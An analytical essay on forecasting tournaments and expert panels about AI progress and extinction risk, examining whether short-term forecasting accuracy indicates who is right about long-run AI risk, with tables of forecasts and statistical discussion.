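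The cases are also a biased sample because they are famous. People still tell the story of Dreyfus losing to a chess program because he later looked right. Many other people must have been wrong about computers in the 1960s and lost the argument, but nobody has written histories of them.

To estimate how often the winning side was right, researchers would have to choose disputes without knowing how they ended. They could take every debate about technology in an archive that recorded votes, pick out the claims that have since resolved, and ask people who haven't seen the votes to judge whether those claims were true. Most of the debates would probably drop out because their claims haven't resolved, and the Toronto debate certainly would.

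## Whether a good forecasting record shows who is right about the long run

Some people think outsiders should trust experts with good track records, and others think disputants should bet. Both groups assume that someone who has been right about events a few years ahead is more likely to be right about the rest of the century. Forecasting tournaments are a good place to test this assumption because the organisers can choose questions before anyone knows the answers and keep every forecast, which avoids the bias that comes from studying famous disputes.

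The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest tournament about threats to human survival, from June to October 2022. Philip Tetlock, whose earlier study linked media fame to worse forecasts, led the project. The 169 participants answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in one of these subjects or in existential risk generally.

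The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, give these numbers the wrong way round. There must have been more than 80 superforecasters, because 88 of them answered the questions about AI risk. The breakdown of the experts also adds up to 80: 32 worked on AI, 15 on existential risk in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate.

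### Paying people to be right and to persuade

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, moved to teams that mixed the two, and finally read other teams' arguments. Phil Tetlock's research team told applicants in its sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that they would compete on both the accuracy of their forecasts and the persuasiveness of their reasons. The tournament offered money for both, as few other disputes about AI have done.

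The organisers could reward accuracy directly on questions that would resolve by 2030. For later dates they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which each participant also predicts what the other superforecasters and experts will say, and the closest predictions earn the best scores. They hoped that people who understand a question well would also be good at predicting what other careful people will conclude.

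But a forecaster can know exactly what her colleagues think, disagree with all of them, and be right. Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring, but Hadshar notes that their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have often discussed forecasts with each other, so they may simply have known their friends' opinions.

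The people with the best reciprocal scores also gave the lowest estimates of risk. Among the AI experts in the top fifth, the median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. But that top fifth was only five people, and nobody knows whether the skill they showed is related to accuracy about 2100.

These were the median forecasts that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive:

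| By the end of | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The disagreement had less effect on what people wanted to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Someone who puts the danger at 0.38% can still think too few people are working on it.

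### Why so few people changed their minds

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce forecasts both groups could accept. That did not happen, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few minds changed, even among the most active participants.

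Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the conditions they worked under. One said that superforecasters and experts began talking to each other only after months of work, when effort was already fading. Another usually waited more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten the reasoning behind the forecast. Participants knew their dozen teammates mostly as anonymous usernames. One commenter put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

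Better conditions probably wouldn't have helped much, since the medians also barely moved in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller 2023 project on AI risk.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else would be.

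The first of these patterns has an innocent explanation, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous in 2060 needn't expect anything strange by 2024. This explanation applies to both sides, since a superforecaster who gave extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.01% ran no more risk of being proved wrong early than an expert who gave it 30%. The overestimates are better evidence of bias, but people often assume that others share their views, whether or not those views are true.

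Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so something more general than the arguments about AI may have shaped their long-run estimates. The experts were also not a random sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and people in that movement were already unusually concerned about extinction.

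### How the forecasts had done by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published that September, reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and chance could easily explain the difference.

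On AI, however, the experts did clearly better, although both groups had expected slower progress. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
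| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

If the four outcomes were independent, an outsider could multiply the ratios and get about 65. If she trusted the two groups equally at first, she would now be 98% confident that the experts were the better guide to AI progress. But language models improved quickly at almost everything during those three years, so the four results are closer to one surprise than to four. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is between 2.2 and 3.7, and her confidence should be between 68% and 79%.

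The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. In both fields, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. They may have understood AI better, or specialists may generally expect too much of the technology they study, and AI happened to be the field where progress was fast.

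Suppose that the experts really did understand AI progress better. That would still leave most of the disagreement about extinction in place. In a survey after the tournament, Hadshar reports, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AI able to replace human labour cheaply) arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who completely gave up her doubts about timing would therefore still be at 1%, half of what the experts thought before making any assumption about timing. (The survey asked about extinction from any cause, so the comparison is slightly generous to her.)

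Neither group of individuals could beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other extending the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Questions about unlikely events are also a poor measure of skill. If one person gives a nuclear attack a 1% chance and another gives it 5%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores differ by only 0.0024. If they give an AI result chances of 10% and 25%, and it happens, their scores differ by about 0.25, a hundred times as much. A few surprises can therefore determine who appears to be the better forecaster.

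Combining forecasts worked better than picking individuals. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant. There was weak evidence that it also beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat extrapolating the trend. For extinction risk, however, the median of all the answers would mostly reflect the superforecasters, because there were 88 of them and only 29 AI experts. If those numbers were reversed, the median would be much higher.

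### What the missing correlation can show

In the follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risk. It found correlations close to zero for every risk it examined, and none was statistically significant. If accurate forecasters had been much more or much less worried than inaccurate ones, an outsider would have had a reason to lean their way.

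An outsider therefore can't choose a side by looking at which one did better on these 38 questions. Accuracy on them may still carry over to the long run. The institute compared accuracy with beliefs about 2100, and nobody can yet check whether those beliefs are right.

Even if accuracy on short-run questions carried over perfectly to the long run, forecasters' records could show no correlation with their long-run estimates. Suppose the right probability of some catastrophe is 1%. The accurate forecasters all say 1%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 0.1% and the other half say 10%. Both groups then average 1% on a logarithmic scale, but the accurate forecasters agree with each other. Comparing how widely estimates vary within each group would help to test for this, although people can also agree because they have read the same things.

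A modest correlation would have been hard to detect anyway. With about 120 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.18 in either direction. Luck in the scores makes real correlations look weaker still. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill, which is plausible when there are 38 questions and some of the outcomes are linked. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and concern would then appear as

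$$0.3 \times \sqrt{0.25} = 0.15$$

The researchers would probably have missed it.

The participants also had a narrow range of skill, since almost all of them were good forecasters by ordinary standards. The educated members of the public whom the institute tested scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but it explains much less of the difference between professional players, because nearly all of them are tall.

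Adding the public's forecasts to the range is difficult because their beliefs about extinction are hard to measure. In one survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage. When they gave odds instead, after seeing examples such as the chance of dying from lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. An employee of the institute expected the wording to affect experts and superforecasters less, since they think about probabilities more often, but the tournament had not tested this.

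The largest difficulty is that the short-term questions differ so much from the long-term ones. A forecaster can predict next year's test scores from recent scores and company spending. To estimate the risk of extinction, a forecaster also has to judge what machines far more capable than today's would do, and whether people could stop them. The no-change rule did well on the 38 questions, but it would give extinction a probability of zero every year, even in the year it happened.

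Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) knew about this problem before the tournament. They wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit the subject poorly because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Luke Muehlhauser had also concluded, in a literature review cited in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, that nobody knows whether good short-term forecasters are also good over the long run.

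### A panel that keeps updating

The tournament's participants stopped revising their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since June 2025 the institute has therefore run a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

Its participants have also expected too little of AI, at least in the short run. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader objected that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had together already solved three. That is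 a good reason not to treat 33% as a precise measure of ability, but the forecast was still too low, because the experts were predicting the score on this small set.

The same thing nearly happened during the panel's survey of April and May 2026. Participants predicted how long a software task an AI system would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, double the figure when the survey opened.

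The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reported these results in June, also includes forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. It defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

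These dates are easy to misquote because they assume that such a system will exist by 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Someone who accepts both of the experts' medians should therefore give it only a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of arriving by 2050. Under the same assumption, the experts' median answers give a 75% chance by 2065, which is 60% overall (0.8 × 0.75), so this person would reach an even chance in about 2057.

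Despite the title, the panel's answers don't show whether its timelines became shorter, because it hadn't answered the question about dates before. The repeated question was about how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

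The gap between the two groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, because the superforecasters moved further. They also now expect general intelligence slightly sooner than the experts do. In the 2022 tournament, months of paid argument hardly moved anyone, so events seem to have changed the superforecasters' minds more than the experts' arguments did. However, the panel has different experts from the tournament, including many economists and policy researchers. The two groups could also agree about how much AI will matter and still disagree about whether it will kill anyone.

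### When a forecast of opinions looks like a probability

The institute misreported the panel's best-known early result as a probability. In 2025, participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average expert's number for this scenario was 23%, and the institute announced that experts saw a 23% chance of it.

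But the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Someone who is sure that the result will be ambiguous, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, should answer 23%, even though she sees no chance that most of the panel will call it rapid. Someone else may expect an outcome so clear that the whole panel agrees, and think there is a 23% chance that it will be the rapid scenario. She also answers 23% if she reports the average share she expects.

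Even with that assumption about averages, an answer of 23% limits the probability of a rapid majority only loosely. Each future in which more than half of the panel chooses "rapid" adds more than half of its own probability to the average, so

$$P(\text{more than half choose rapid}) < \frac{0.23}{0.5} = 46\%$$

The true figure could be anything from zero to almost 46%.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed this out in November 2025. One of the researchers at first defended describing the answers as probabilities, but by early December the institute had changed its wording. In the revised report, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Readers had also complained that no option fitted people who expected less progress than the slow scenario, which included household robots and AI that could do half of the freelance programming jobs lasting about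 eight hours.

The question about general intelligence in 2026 avoids confusing shares with probabilities because forecasters estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that such AI exists. But the panel's opinion still decides the answer, so forecasters must predict what experts will believe as well as what machines will do. Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness, which is difficult to avoid when the event is decades away or hard to define.

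### People who expected fast progress

Most participants in the tournament and the panel had underestimated AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined a very different group of 421 people, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter, who had made forecasts for 2025 at the end of 2024. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

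They predicted most test results well:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
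| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Their one overestimate of a test score, on SWE-bench Verified, may have been partly due to faulty questions. Epoch AI doubted this, but The Decoder's "OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on" describes a later OpenAI audit of 138 hard problems. At least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct answers. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored only about 84%, below the median forecast.

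The revenue error was larger. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion. So people who were more optimistic about AI progress than almost anyone else still greatly underestimated how much customers would pay for AI.

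They were less successful with OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for the ability to act independently. All three rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, and the answers depended partly on OpenAI's willingness to report bad news about its products.

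Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive forecasts for 2025 than those who expected them later. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The near-tie arises partly because people can expect the same test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027", and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, have timelines that differ by decades, partly because Lifland considers rising scores stronger evidence that AI is approaching human ability than Erdil does. No number of correct forecasts about scores can show which of them is right about the strength of that evidence.

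### What the questions for 2030 could settle

The next large group of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. It includes questions about American spending on computer research, employment in rich countries, and software's share of the American economy. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour, and if he doesn't, it will be 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.1, in the superforecasters' favour.

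The Forecasting Research Institute will then be able to test the assumption about track records over a longer period. It has the same people's forecasts for both dates, so it can check whether those who did best on the 38 early questions also do best on the later ones. If the scores in both rounds follow roughly a bell curve and have a correlation of *r*, the better of two randomly chosen people in the first round will also be the better one in the second with probability

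$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.5 would make this 67%, so an outsider would have good reason to look at track records when experts disagree about the next eight years. A correlation of 0.2 would make it only 56%. The institute also plans to check whether people who do well in 2030 hold different views about existential risk from those who do badly. The longer questions should make that comparison more informative than the one in 2025.

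Both comparisons will depend on forecasts from 2022. Someone who misjudged language models then may have learned a lot from the mistake, and her old scores would not reflect it. The monthly panel can help because its members keep forecasting, so the institute can see who improves.

If humanity survives to 2030, that will be almost no evidence about whether the tournament's superforecasters or its experts were better at forecasting extinction by that date. The superforecasters' median forecast implies a 99.9999% chance of survival and the experts' implies 99.98%, so the likelihood ratio would be 1.0002 in the superforecasters' favour.
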